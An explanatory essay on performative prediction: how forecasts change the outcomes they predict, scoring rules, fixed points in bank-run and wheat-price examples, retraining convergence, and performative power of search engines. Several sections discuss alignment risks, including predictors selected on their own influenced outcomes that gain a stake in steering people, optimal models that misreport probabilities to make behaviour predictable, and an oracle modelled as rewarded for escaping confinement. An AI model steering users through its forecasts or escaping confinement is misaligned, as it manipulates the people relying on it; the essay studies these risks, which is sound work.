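# When the use of a forecasting system's predictions creates alignment problems

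## What is a pure forecasting system, and what could be at stake in its use?

A forecasting system, or predictor, is a system whose only output is a statement of how likely something is. Weather services run such systems, banks use them to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and AI developers now train language models to put probabilities on elections and football matches. The output can be a single number, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, or a set of probabilities covering every possible outcome. A pure forecasting system does nothing else. If a forecast leads to a share purchase or a refused loan, that is because a person read it and acted, or because someone wrote software that acts on it.

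People act on forecasts, and some of their actions change the events being forecast. If a prominent economist announces that a run on a bank is likely, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the run. Economists worried about this long before machine learning, because it seemed to rule out correct forecasts of the economy. AI safety researchers also worry that a very capable predictor might, through its answers alone, push events toward outcomes its users would not choose.

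### Predictors, agents and oracles

A pure forecasting system is usually contrasted with an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) define agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. They treat agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how intelligent the system is, how goal-directed it is, and its "affordances", meaning the actions open to it.

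In chess, for example, one program might estimate White's chance of winning from a given position, while another picks White's moves in order to win. The first may contain just as much chess knowledge as the second. But its estimates are good if they match how such games turn out, whoever wins, while the second program's moves are good only if they help White.

It is easy to turn a predictor into an agent. A program that only estimates how good a chess position is becomes the main component of a chess player once someone adds a rule that tries each legal move and plays the one with the highest resulting estimate. Bengio and colleagues describe the general method as asking the predictor what one should do to reach some goal, acting on the answer, feeding back what happens, and repeating. So whether a forecasting system stays pure depends on both how people build it and what they connect it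 to.

A predictor can also forecast the behaviour of agents without being an agent itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an honest predictor that models people's planning and deception, and even the effects of its own published answers. These remain predictions about the world rather than choices made to bring about a preferred outcome. Most of the difficulty is in making sure that a real system works this way.

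In AI research, "alignment" means, roughly, that a system's behaviour serves what its developers and users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe misalignment as the production of outputs that systematically steer decisions towards outcomes other than the intended ones. A system that never acts can still be misaligned in this sense, because people may base decisions on its outputs. Since the steering must be systematic, pushing decisions in a particular direction, a predictor that gets a harvest wrong for lack of data has made an error but is not thereby misaligned. The same paper's safety argument does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes of this kind or deliberate misuse by people.

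Prediction has seemed a safe use of powerful AI because it removes most of the ways a system could influence the world. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines this idea, defining an "Oracle AI" as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The paper's concern is that a superintelligent system could direct the future according to flawed goals, and it finds that restricting the system to answering questions still leaves considerable challenges. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that even a perfectly confined AI can still affect the world through its answers.

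### Scoring a forecast that cannot change anything

It is hard to call a single probability forecast wrong, since a dry day doesn't contradict a 70% chance of rain. One remedy is to look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration isn't enough by itself. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a service that forecasts a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing a day for a picnic.

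Forecasters use scoring rules, which assign a number to each combination of forecast and outcome. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting something other than their true belief, and strictly proper if doing so always worsens it. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses as the benchmark for an unskilled forecaster.

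Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use an equivalent version called the quadratic score, for which higher is better. For a yes-or-no event it comes to

S = 1 − 2(p − y)²

where p is the reported probability and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. Suppose the true probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7 and no forecast can affect it. A forecaster who knows this could report 0.7, or could exaggerate and report 0.9.

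| Report | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.7 × 0.98 − 0.3 × 0.62 = 0.50 |

Exaggeration pays a little if it rains and costs a lot if it doesn't, and on balance it loses. Understating by the same amount, with a report of 0.5, also gives an expected score of 0.50. For a true probability q, the expected score is

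1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)²

The last term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero when p equals q. The middle term depends only on how uncertain the event is. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.58 on this rain but would expect 0.82 on an event with a true probability of 0.9, because that event is easier to predict. As long as q is fixed, the forecaster cannot change the middle term, so it maximizes its expected score by reporting honestly.

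According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the event, an assumption John McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. The assumption now matters for language models as well as human forecasters. The benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) grades language models' forecasts with the Brier score, and the standard objective for training these models to predict text is the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper.

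### Forecasts that change what they are about

A performative prediction influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. In the first, a video platform's model estimates that a visitor will like a video, so the platform displays it prominently and the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. This forecast is self-fulfilling because acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely. In the second, a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road, so drivers switch to that road and it fills up. Here, acting on the forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely, so the forecast is self-defeating.

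Boeken and colleagues use the words more strictly, calling a forecast self-fulfilling if it causes itself to be correct and self-defeating if it causes itself to be incorrect. The looser usage leaves open whether the navigation service could have allowed for the drivers' reaction and found a forecast that stays correct after they see it (a "fixed point").

Almost any prediction that people hear about changes something, though not always the thing it predicts. Ortmann (2025), in *Performative paternalism*, calls a theory or prediction "generically performative" if spreading it has any effect on the world, and "reflexively performative" if it affects what it describes in a way that bears on its accuracy. The theory of nuclear fission was generically performative because it made the bomb possible, but it did not alter how atoms split. A theory of option prices arguably changed trading at the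 Chicago Board Options Exchange once traders there adopted it, and prices moved closer to those the theory predicted.

The distinction depends on the question as much as on the forecaster. A rain forecast changes how many people carry umbrellas but not whether it rains. If the same service forecast umbrella sales, its forecast could well affect those sales. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) lists weather among the fields where feedback from predictions is less common, and product recommendation and medical diagnosis among those where it is common.

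A forecast's influence on what it predicts isn't necessarily bad. Hospitals use models that estimate which patients are likely to return soon after discharge so that staff can follow up and keep them well. When the follow-up works, the forecast is self-defeating, because patients who were expected to return don't need to. Self-fulfilling forecasts can be useful too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a shared roadmap for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace.

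### Stakes for users and a stake of the system

Calling a forecast "high-stakes" can conflate two things. Stakes for users are what the people affected stand to gain or lose depending on the forecast. A stake of the system is a feature of how a predictor is scored, trained or selected that favours some real-world outcomes over others. It need not involve anything like a wish. If developers keep the versions of a model whose forecasts led to a certain kind of result and discard the rest, the surviving model has a stake in this sense, whether or not it represents that result as a goal. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

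A prediction can have high stakes for people without there being a stake of the system, and the reverse is also possible. A bank might train a credit model once, on loans made before the model existed, and never update it. An applicant's home may depend on the model's estimate, but nothing in the training favoured default over repayment. A video platform, on the other hand, might test several models on live visitors and keep whichever one predicts clicks best. Visitors lose little by watching a dull video, but the test can favour a model that makes their behaviour easier to predict, which is a stake of the system.

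*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which a predictor with no stake in the outcome influenced people's choices. Participants repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI system predicted their choice. The predictions were arbitrary and never updated. The system always predicted two boxes for some participants and always one for others, and participants did not know this. Their behaviour still differed depending on which prediction they saw, even after they had watched it fail repeatedly. When the system always predicted two boxes, participants' choices shifted in a way that made it more accurate, while its accuracy stayed about the same when it always predicted one. An observer who looked only at the track record in the two-box condition might have concluded that the system was learning.

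Armstrong and O'Rourke start from the opposite extreme. They assume the worst and model an oracle that earns its highest reward by escaping from confinement, so it has a stake by construction. When a system has a stake, better accuracy may not help, and its developers have to change how they train or select it. When the forecast instead matters a lot to its users, the obvious things to work on are its accuracy and the decisions people base on it.

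### Four conditions

Four conditions bear on whether a predictor's influence becomes an alignment problem:

1. People rely on the forecast, in the sense that their decisions change when the forecast changes.
2. Their reaction changes the outcome that the forecast is about.
3. More than one forecast would come true if someone announced it.
4. Developers score, train or select the predictor on outcomes that its own forecasts have influenced.

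A loan can meet all of them. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because its model rates them as likely to default, and the extra burden can then cause the default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the applicant would default with probability 5% at a low rate and 30% at a high one, and that the bank charges the high rate whenever the model's estimate is above 15%. An estimate of 5% leads to the low rate and is correct, but an estimate of 30% leads to the high rate and is also correct. The bank therefore can't choose between them on accuracy alone, although the lower estimate is better for the applicant. Only one estimate would be correct if the bank charged everyone the same rate or if the rate made no difference to repayment.

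Suppose also that the bank retrains the model every year on its own loan records. Applicants with an estimate of 30% defaulted 30% of the time, so the records match the estimate, but they don't show what would have happened at the lower rate. If the bank instead runs two models side by side and keeps the one with the better score, it compares them on outcomes that each model helped to produce. This tends to favour whichever outcome is easier to forecast, whether or not the applicant wants it.

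Once people react to a forecast, scoring it on the results can be enough to reward an inaccurate one, even when a single accurate forecast exists. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which exactly one forecast would come true but a different, inaccurate forecast has a higher expected score.

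## Can a forecast that changes the outcome still come true?

Rewarding a forecaster for announcing the forecast that would come true makes sense only if such a forecast exists. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that in economics it does not. According to Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), he wrote his book on the subject while at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service forecast business conditions from a set of curves. Morgenstern thought an economy was too complex to show the regular patterns these forecasters looked for. He also argued that better curves would not help, because any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

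Morgenstern compared forecasting to Sherlock Holmes's attempts to outguess Professor Moriarty. Each man's best move depends on what he expects the other to do. If Moriarty can work out what Holmes predicts, he has a reason to do something else, which Holmes must then allow for, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought that adding more people made this worse. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, he saw this regress as a problem for predictions about society in general, but not for predictions about nature.

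In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton defined the term as a false view of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. In his invented example, the Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton called the result a "reign of error", because whoever spread the rumour can cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right from the start.

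The philosopher Karl Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, used the name "Oedipus effect" for any influence of a prediction on the event it predicts. In the Greek myth, an oracle predicts that Oedipus will kill his father, and the prediction sets off the events that lead to the killing. Popper used the idea to criticize psychoanalysts who treated their patients' responses as evidence for their theories. If an analyst's expectations influence how patients respond, the responses may fit the theory even if it is wrong, so they are poor evidence for it.

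### The answer of 1954

In 1954, two papers answered Morgenstern, one about prices and the other about elections. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. In their model, as described by Palacio-Vera (2023) in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, a commodity's price depends on the price suppliers expect, which depends on the published forecast.

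Suppose that when farmers expect wheat to sell for E dollars a bushel, they plant enough to make the price 12 − 0.5E dollars (the numbers are invented). The higher the price they expect, the more they plant, and the lower the price turns out to be. Without a published forecast they expect $4, so the price is $10, and a forecaster who privately predicts $10 is right. If the forecaster publishes that figure and the farmers believe it, they plant more and the price is only $7. Publishing $7 would lead to a price of $8.50, and publishing $8.50 would lead to $7.75. Each price is half as far from $8 as the one before, so these reactions converge, unlike the endless chain Morgenstern described. If the forecaster publishes $8 at the outset and the farmers believe it, the price is $8 and the forecast is correct.

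Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election forecasts, which might move voters towards the party that is ahead (a bandwagon effect) or the party that is behind (an underdog effect). *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* tested for both effects in a survey experiment and found evidence only of a bandwagon effect. Simon's result holds whichever way voters move.

The general argument uses a response function R, where R(p) is the probability of the event after someone announces the forecast p. Here, a forecast p comes true if R(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of R. Both papers showed that R has at least one fixed point if it is continuous, meaning that a gradual change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. For quantities such as prices, the outcome must also stay within fixed bounds.

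For a single probability the proof is short. Let

D(p) = R(p) − p

be the amount by which the actual probability exceeds the forecast. A probability can't be below 0, so D(0) = R(0) is zero or more. It can't be above 1 either, so D(1) = R(1) − 1 is zero or less. If R is continuous, so is D, and by the intermediate value theorem a continuous function cannot get from one side of zero to the other without being zero somewhere in between. Wherever D(p) = 0, R(p) = p, and the forecast comes true.

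Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present this as a drawing exercise. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the outcome runs up the side. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts with more than two possible outcomes.

The proof shows that a correct public forecast exists, but Palacio-Vera points out that finding it requires knowing the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose the wheat farmers expected a price halfway between the forecast and their old figure of $4. The correct forecast would then be $8.80. If the forecaster assumed full belief and announced $8, the price would be $9.

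Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a richer model, a whole economy of people trading under uncertainty, where a public prediction has to be statistically correct. Jordan found that a correct prediction might not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it used only a very narrow class of data. So the 1954 theorem refutes the claim that reactions must always defeat a forecast, but it doesn't guarantee a correct forecast in every market.

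### When no forecast comes true

The proof fails if the response to the forecast jumps. Suppose a government guarantees a bank's deposits whenever the published probability of a run is 50% or more. The probability of a run is 10% with the guarantee and 70% without it. Any forecast below 50% leaves the bank without a guarantee, so the true probability is 70% and the forecast is too low. Any forecast of 50% or more brings the guarantee, so the true probability is 10% and the forecast is too high. D(p) jumps from positive to negative without being zero, so no published forecast for this bank can be correct, as Morgenstern argued.

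If the government instead responded gradually, so that the probability of a run fell steadily from 70% to 10% as the forecast rose from 45% to 55%, a forecast of about 49% would come true. A crowd of depositors who each panic at a different forecast level might well produce a gradual response like this. A single official or computer program with a fixed cut-off is more likely to produce a jump. Some jumps still allow a correct forecast. In the earlier loan example, two estimates were correct because the jump went in the same direction as the forecast.

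In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) handles jumps by requiring only that forecasts be calibrated over many cases, not that each one match its outcome, and by letting the forecaster choose among forecasts at random. In the guarantee example, the forecaster could announce 49% for two-thirds of banks and 50% for the rest. Runs would then occur at 70% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 50% overall, which is close to the average forecast. But the forecasts would be off by 21 percentage points for the first group and 40 for the second, and anyone who checked the groups separately would notice.

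Perdomo proved that an algorithm can learn forecasts that pass a chosen set of calibration checks by making predictions and observing the outcomes, without knowing the response function in advance. The function can be discontinuous anywhere, as long as the outcomes are bounded. This partly answers Palacio-Vera's objection about what forecasters must know. But the algorithm needs many cases, because the calibration error shrinks only with the square root of their number. A hospital that makes predictions about thousands of patients could collect enough cases, but a forecaster of one country's annual growth would need a very long time to do so.

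### Three accurate forecasts of the same bank run

Often the trouble is that too many forecasts would come true. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the run has the probability

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

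When p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and R(p) = p. All three forecasts therefore come true. At any other value the product is not zero and the forecast is wrong, though sometimes only slightly. Announcing 0.5 leads to a run with probability 0.476, and announcing 0.7 leads to a run with probability 0.718.

Those small errors matter if the newspaper learns from them. Suppose it covers many similar banks, and each month it publishes as its forecast the share of them that had runs the month before. Ignoring chance variation, each new forecast is then R applied to the previous one.

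| First forecast | After 5 months | After 10 months | After 15 months | After 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.454 | 0.223 | 0.104 | 0.100 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.65 | 0.721 | 0.827 | 0.887 | 0.899 |

If a forecast is near 0.6, its distance from 0.6 grows by a factor of about 1.2 each month. Forecasts near 0.1 or 0.9 instead move closer to those values, with the distance multiplied each month by about 0.4 near 0.1 and about 0.64 near 0.9. A forecast of 0.6 is as accurate as one of 0.1 or 0.9, but to stay there the newspaper would have to publish exactly 0.6 every month. If its first forecast is slightly below 0.6, there are eventually runs at 10% of the banks, and if it is slightly above, at 90%.

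A forecaster never faces this choice with wheat farmers, because they react in the opposite way from depositors. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same as others. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. When people react like this, R falls as the forecast rises, so D falls throughout and can be zero only once. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, so R rises with the forecast and can cross the diagonal several times. Palacio-Vera finds that if everyone in a group of trackers believes the forecaster, the forecaster can make a correct public prediction even when a correct private one is impossible.

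There can be just one fixed point even when a higher forecast makes the outcome more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this is the case if changing the forecast always changes the outcome's probability by a smaller amount. The newspaper's readers don't meet this condition around 0.6, where raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the probability of a run by more than one point.

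### What accuracy leaves open

Across 100 such banks, there would be about 10, 60 or 90 runs, depending on which of the three forecasts the newspaper printed. Its record would look equally good in each case, because the share of banks with runs would match the published figure. As with the two loan estimates, an editor could not choose on accuracy alone. A scoring rule does rank the three forecasts, but by how predictable they make the outcome. Printing 0.1 because bank runs ruin people is sensible, but it relies on a preference about what should happen to the banks.

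A correct prediction of what would happen without any forecast can also become wrong once it is published. Suppose 40% of the banks would have runs if the newspaper printed nothing. If it prints 40%, readers react and the figure falls to 35.5%.

Merton's definition fits this case badly because it requires the original belief to be false, and none of the three forecasts is false once the newspaper has printed it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) widens the definition to include "arbitrary" beliefs, where a different belief would have created a different reality. It also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what happened and think the belief merely reflected the facts. Readers of the newspaper could easily make this mistake, because a well-informed forecast about a bank that was going to fail anyway would have the same track record.

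A calibrated forecast of bank runs can be useless, like the constant 30% rain forecast. Perdomo shows that when predictions shape outcomes, a predictor can pass very demanding calibration checks and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, if depositors made any announced probability come true, a newspaper could pass every check by printing 50% for every bank.

The numbers in the bank-run example are invented, and real banks seem to depend less on what people believe about them. Biggs reviews studies of American banks from before federal deposit insurance and finds good evidence that runs could force sound banks to suspend withdrawals. Researchers could not distinguish banks that suspended and later reopened in the panic of 1893 from banks that escaped trouble. But there is little evidence that runs often made solvent banks fail. Banks that failed in the 1930s already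 differed from those that survived, even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's story. Large depositors knew more about a bank's finances, and their confidence could keep a solvent bank from failing.

Biggs also describes an online experiment with songs in which researchers reversed the displayed popularity rankings partway through. Listeners then downloaded more of the songs that had been least popular and fewer of the favourites, but the very best songs gradually rose again. The false belief about popularity changed what people downloaded, but the quality of the songs limited the effect.

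Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that if a model reliably reports fixed points, people could try to use it only where there is a single one and it is desirable. Otherwise someone has to choose among the fixed points, or the system has to report them all and let its users choose. People can sometimes also change the response itself. Biggs cites an estimate that deposit insurance introduced by individual American states halved the number of suspensions caused by runs in the 1920s. If insurance kept the probability of a run below 20% whatever the newspaper printed, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 could no longer come true.

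## What happens when a model is retrained on the results of its own predictions?

The newspaper that printed last month's share of bank runs as this month's forecast was retraining a model with a single number in it. Banks, schools and video platforms retrain larger models in much the same way, and each new version learns from data that the previous version helped to produce. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this process settles on a stable model and how good that model is. Their framework has since grown into a research field, which Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*.

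### From a model to the data it produces

The response function in the previous section turns one announced number into one probability. A credit model instead gives each applicant a separate estimate based on features such as income and past payments, and applicants who know this can change those features. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a family buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books in a household to predict students' success.

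Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues represent such cases with a distribution map, D. For a model with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts), D(θ) is the population of features and outcomes that results from deploying it. The map doesn't specify why the data change. Borrowers may be gaming the model, or the bank may be charging some of them more because of its estimates. In the basic version, the data depend only on the model currently deployed, so deploying the same model twice produces the same population both times. This is a strong simplification for borrowers, since one default can make every later loan harder to repay. Later researchers have relaxed this assumption.

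How strongly people react is the map's sensitivity. The map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and φ,

W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖

The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two sets of parameters. On the left, W is the "earth mover's" distance between the two populations. If each population were a heap of earth, W would be the shortest average distance the earth would have to move to turn one heap into the other. So a small ε means similar models produce similar data, and an ε of zero means the choice of model does not affect the data.

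Now let Risk(θ, D) be the average error of model θ on data D, for example its average Brier score. There are two natural ways to call a model the best:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower risk on the data that the stable model produces.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)), which is a model's error on the data that its own use produces.

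Testing a model for stability means comparing it with other models on the data that result from its deployment. Testing for optimality means judging each model on the data that would result from its own deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected after deployment don't contradict the model, even if another model would do better once deployed.

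Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. Developers can train a new model on the data from the deployed one and see whether it does any better on that data. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to confirm a model is optimal, developers would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce if deployed. Unless they have a good simulation of how people react, they can only find that out by deploying the other models.

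### When retraining settles down

Let G(θ) be the model with the lowest risk on the data that model θ produces. Each round of retraining replaces the current model θ with G(θ). A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, meaning G(θ) = θ.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that there is exactly one stable model, and that retraining converges to it from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β

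After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times what it was at the start.

The constant γ measures the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values. If γ is large, the data determine the model firmly. The constant β measures how much a change in a data point can alter the gradient of the loss, which determines how that point shifts the parameters during training. So the condition is that the strength of people's reactions, multiplied by β, must be less than γ.

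The proof compares two possible models, θ and φ. Since G(φ) is the best model for φ's data, the average gradient at G(φ) is zero on those data. On θ's data it need not be zero, but θ's data differ from φ's by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so the gradient there can be at most βε‖θ − φ‖. On the other hand, G(θ) is the best model for θ's data, and a loss with curvature γ must have a gradient of at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ at the point G(φ). Putting the two bounds together,

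γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖

Dividing by γ shows that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is exactly one fixed point and that repeated retraining converges to it. The 1954 theorem showed only that a correct public forecast exists, while the retraining result also gives a way to find a stable model.

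The newspaper example does not meet the condition. For a single forecast scored by squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε would have to be below 1, but the slope of the response near 0.6 is greater than 1. The word "stable" can mislead here because it applies to all three of the newspaper's correct forecasts, including 0.6, although retraining moves the forecast away from 0.6 after even the smallest error.

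Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions is dropped. Neural networks generally violate the assumption about curvature. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, got around this problem by measuring sensitivity in terms of the models' predictions. Networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions, and people who see only the predictions would react to them in the same way. Discontinuities are harder to handle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a case in which a discontinuous distribution map leaves no stable model, much like the deposit guarantee that took effect at a forecast of 50%. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), the usual convergence results still require low sensitivity relative to curvature.

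Developers also have to choose between releasing an updated model after every new case and collecting many cases first. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that both approaches converge under the same limit on ε. Updating after every case works well when people react weakly to the predictions. When they react strongly, collecting many cases before each release tends to converge faster and needs fewer releases, but it takes more data.

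### A stable model and an optimal one

Suppose half of a video platform's visitors are fans of cooking videos. Without any forecasts, 70% of fans and 30% of other visitors would watch a new one. The platform's model has one parameter, θ. It forecasts a probability of 0.5 + θ for fans and 0.5 − θ for everyone else, and the platform displays the video more prominently to people with higher forecasts. As a result, fans watch with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ and other visitors with probability 0.3 − 0.2θ. (The numbers are invented, but the algebra is that of a biased coin in the 2020 paper.)

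A model trained on data from before its deployment has θ = 0.2 and forecasts 70% for fans. Once it is in use, 74% of them watch. The retrained model forecasts 74%, and 74.8% watch. The next two forecasts are 74.8% and 74.96%, and the sequence converges to 75%, where forecast and outcome agree. Here ε is 0.2 and γ equals β, so each round leaves a fifth of the remaining distance to 75%, as the theorem predicts.

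For these visitors the performative risk works out to

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

which is lowest at θ = 1/3, not at the stable value of 1/4.

| Model | Forecast for fans | Fans who then watch | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before deployment | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model overestimates the share of fans who will watch by almost seven percentage points and underestimates the share of other visitors by the same amount. It still has the lowest error, because its exaggerated forecasts make fans more likely to watch and other visitors less likely to, which makes both groups easier to predict. If the platform retrained this model on its own data, it would find that only 76.7% of fans had watched, lower the forecast, and end up back at 75%.

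The difference is small in this example. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models must lie close together when people react weakly to predictions and the loss is well behaved. Otherwise they can be far apart, as in the newspaper example. The newspaper's three correct forecasts have squared errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. If it announced that a run was certain, runs would follow at 94.6% of banks and its error would be 0.054, the lowest of any forecast it could print.

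### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways in which a model can achieve a low performative risk. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement. Adding and subtracting θ's error on the current data gives

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is θ's error on the current data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The term in brackets is the change in θ's error when deploying θ changes the data, and reducing that term is steering.

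If the video platform replaces its stable model with the optimal one, the first term rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944 because the new forecasts fit current visitors worse. The steering term is −0.0111, which brings the total to 0.1833. The platform therefore gains more by changing what people watch than it loses by fitting current visitors less well.

Which term matters depends on how the developers choose the new model. Retraining on last month's data minimizes only the first term, because no candidate model can affect data already collected. The newspaper's forecasts can still rise to 0.9 and cause the banks to fail, but the training step never compares a world with many bank runs to one with few. A live test of several models, by contrast, selects on the sum of both terms, which can give the system a stake in how many runs occur.

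Developers who want an optimal model mostly have to experiment in roughly this way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe algorithms that reduce the number of trials. After deploying one model, developers can calculate how well any other would have done on the same data, and the sensitivity ε limits how much that result could change if they deployed the other model instead. They can therefore rule out some models without deploying them.

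### How far can a platform move people?

Steering is only possible if predictions change what people do. A traffic service with millions of users can empty one road and fill another, while the same forecast from a service with a hundred users changes nothing. *Performative power* is a measure of this ability, which *Performative Power* (2022) introduced. For a given set of changes that a platform could make to its algorithm, it is

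P = the largest value, over those changes, of the average distance between each user's behaviour now and their behaviour after the change

The definition of performative power, P, applies to any measurable behaviour, such as clicks, purchases or routes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that under suitable conditions, P limits what a firm can gain by steering. If the firm deploys the best model for current data, that model's performative risk exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times P. A firm with no performative power therefore gains nothing by steering and can only learn from the data. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power and personalized predictions increase it, but two firms offering perfect substitutes have none, because users can switch.

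*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the performative power of search engines. A search engine ranks results largely by how relevant it expects them to be, and the ranking affects which ones people click. The researchers could not change Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension, Powermeter, that altered the results page before the user saw it. For each new search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements or shopping boxes. These changes took about 40 milliseconds, too little time for users to notice.

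Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all of them on Google. Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24%, and when the extension moved it down two places, it lost more than half its clicks. On the few searches that brought up a shopping box, advertisements, the box and a drop of one place together reduced its clicks by 66%. These figures are lower bounds on Google's power over clicks, because Google could make much bigger changes. But the researchers recruited the participants personally, so other users may react more or less strongly.

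The experiment also produced several stable rankings. Whichever order the extension used, the top result got the most clicks on average, so in each case the clicks would have confirmed the ranking of an engine that ranked results by clicks. Quality still had some effect, since the result Google ranked first got more clicks in the top position than the other results did when the extension put them there.

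The researchers had in mind a 2017 antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner consider a hypothetical rival that gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, 70% of them while it ranks in the top two. If demotion reduces the clicks it gets from those top positions by about 53%, Google can influence about 30% of the site's search traffic.

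None of this shows that Google trains its ranking to steer people. Performative power is an ability, and a system can have a lot of it even if its training never rewarded it for changing how people use the web. The reverse case is less worrying, because a model that developers had selected for steering people would have little effect if nobody reacted to its predictions.

### Perfectly calibrated and no use

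Stable models can be far from optimal. Perdomo's example of forecasts that are calibrated but explain none of the variation in outcomes is an extreme case. These forecasts can pass very strict tests.

Each test is a function c(x, p) of a person's features x and the forecast p. A predictor passes if c(x, p)(y − p) averages close to zero, where y is the outcome. With a suitable c, a test can detect errors among, say, young borrowers with forecasts around 30%. Passing every test in a collection is called multicalibration.

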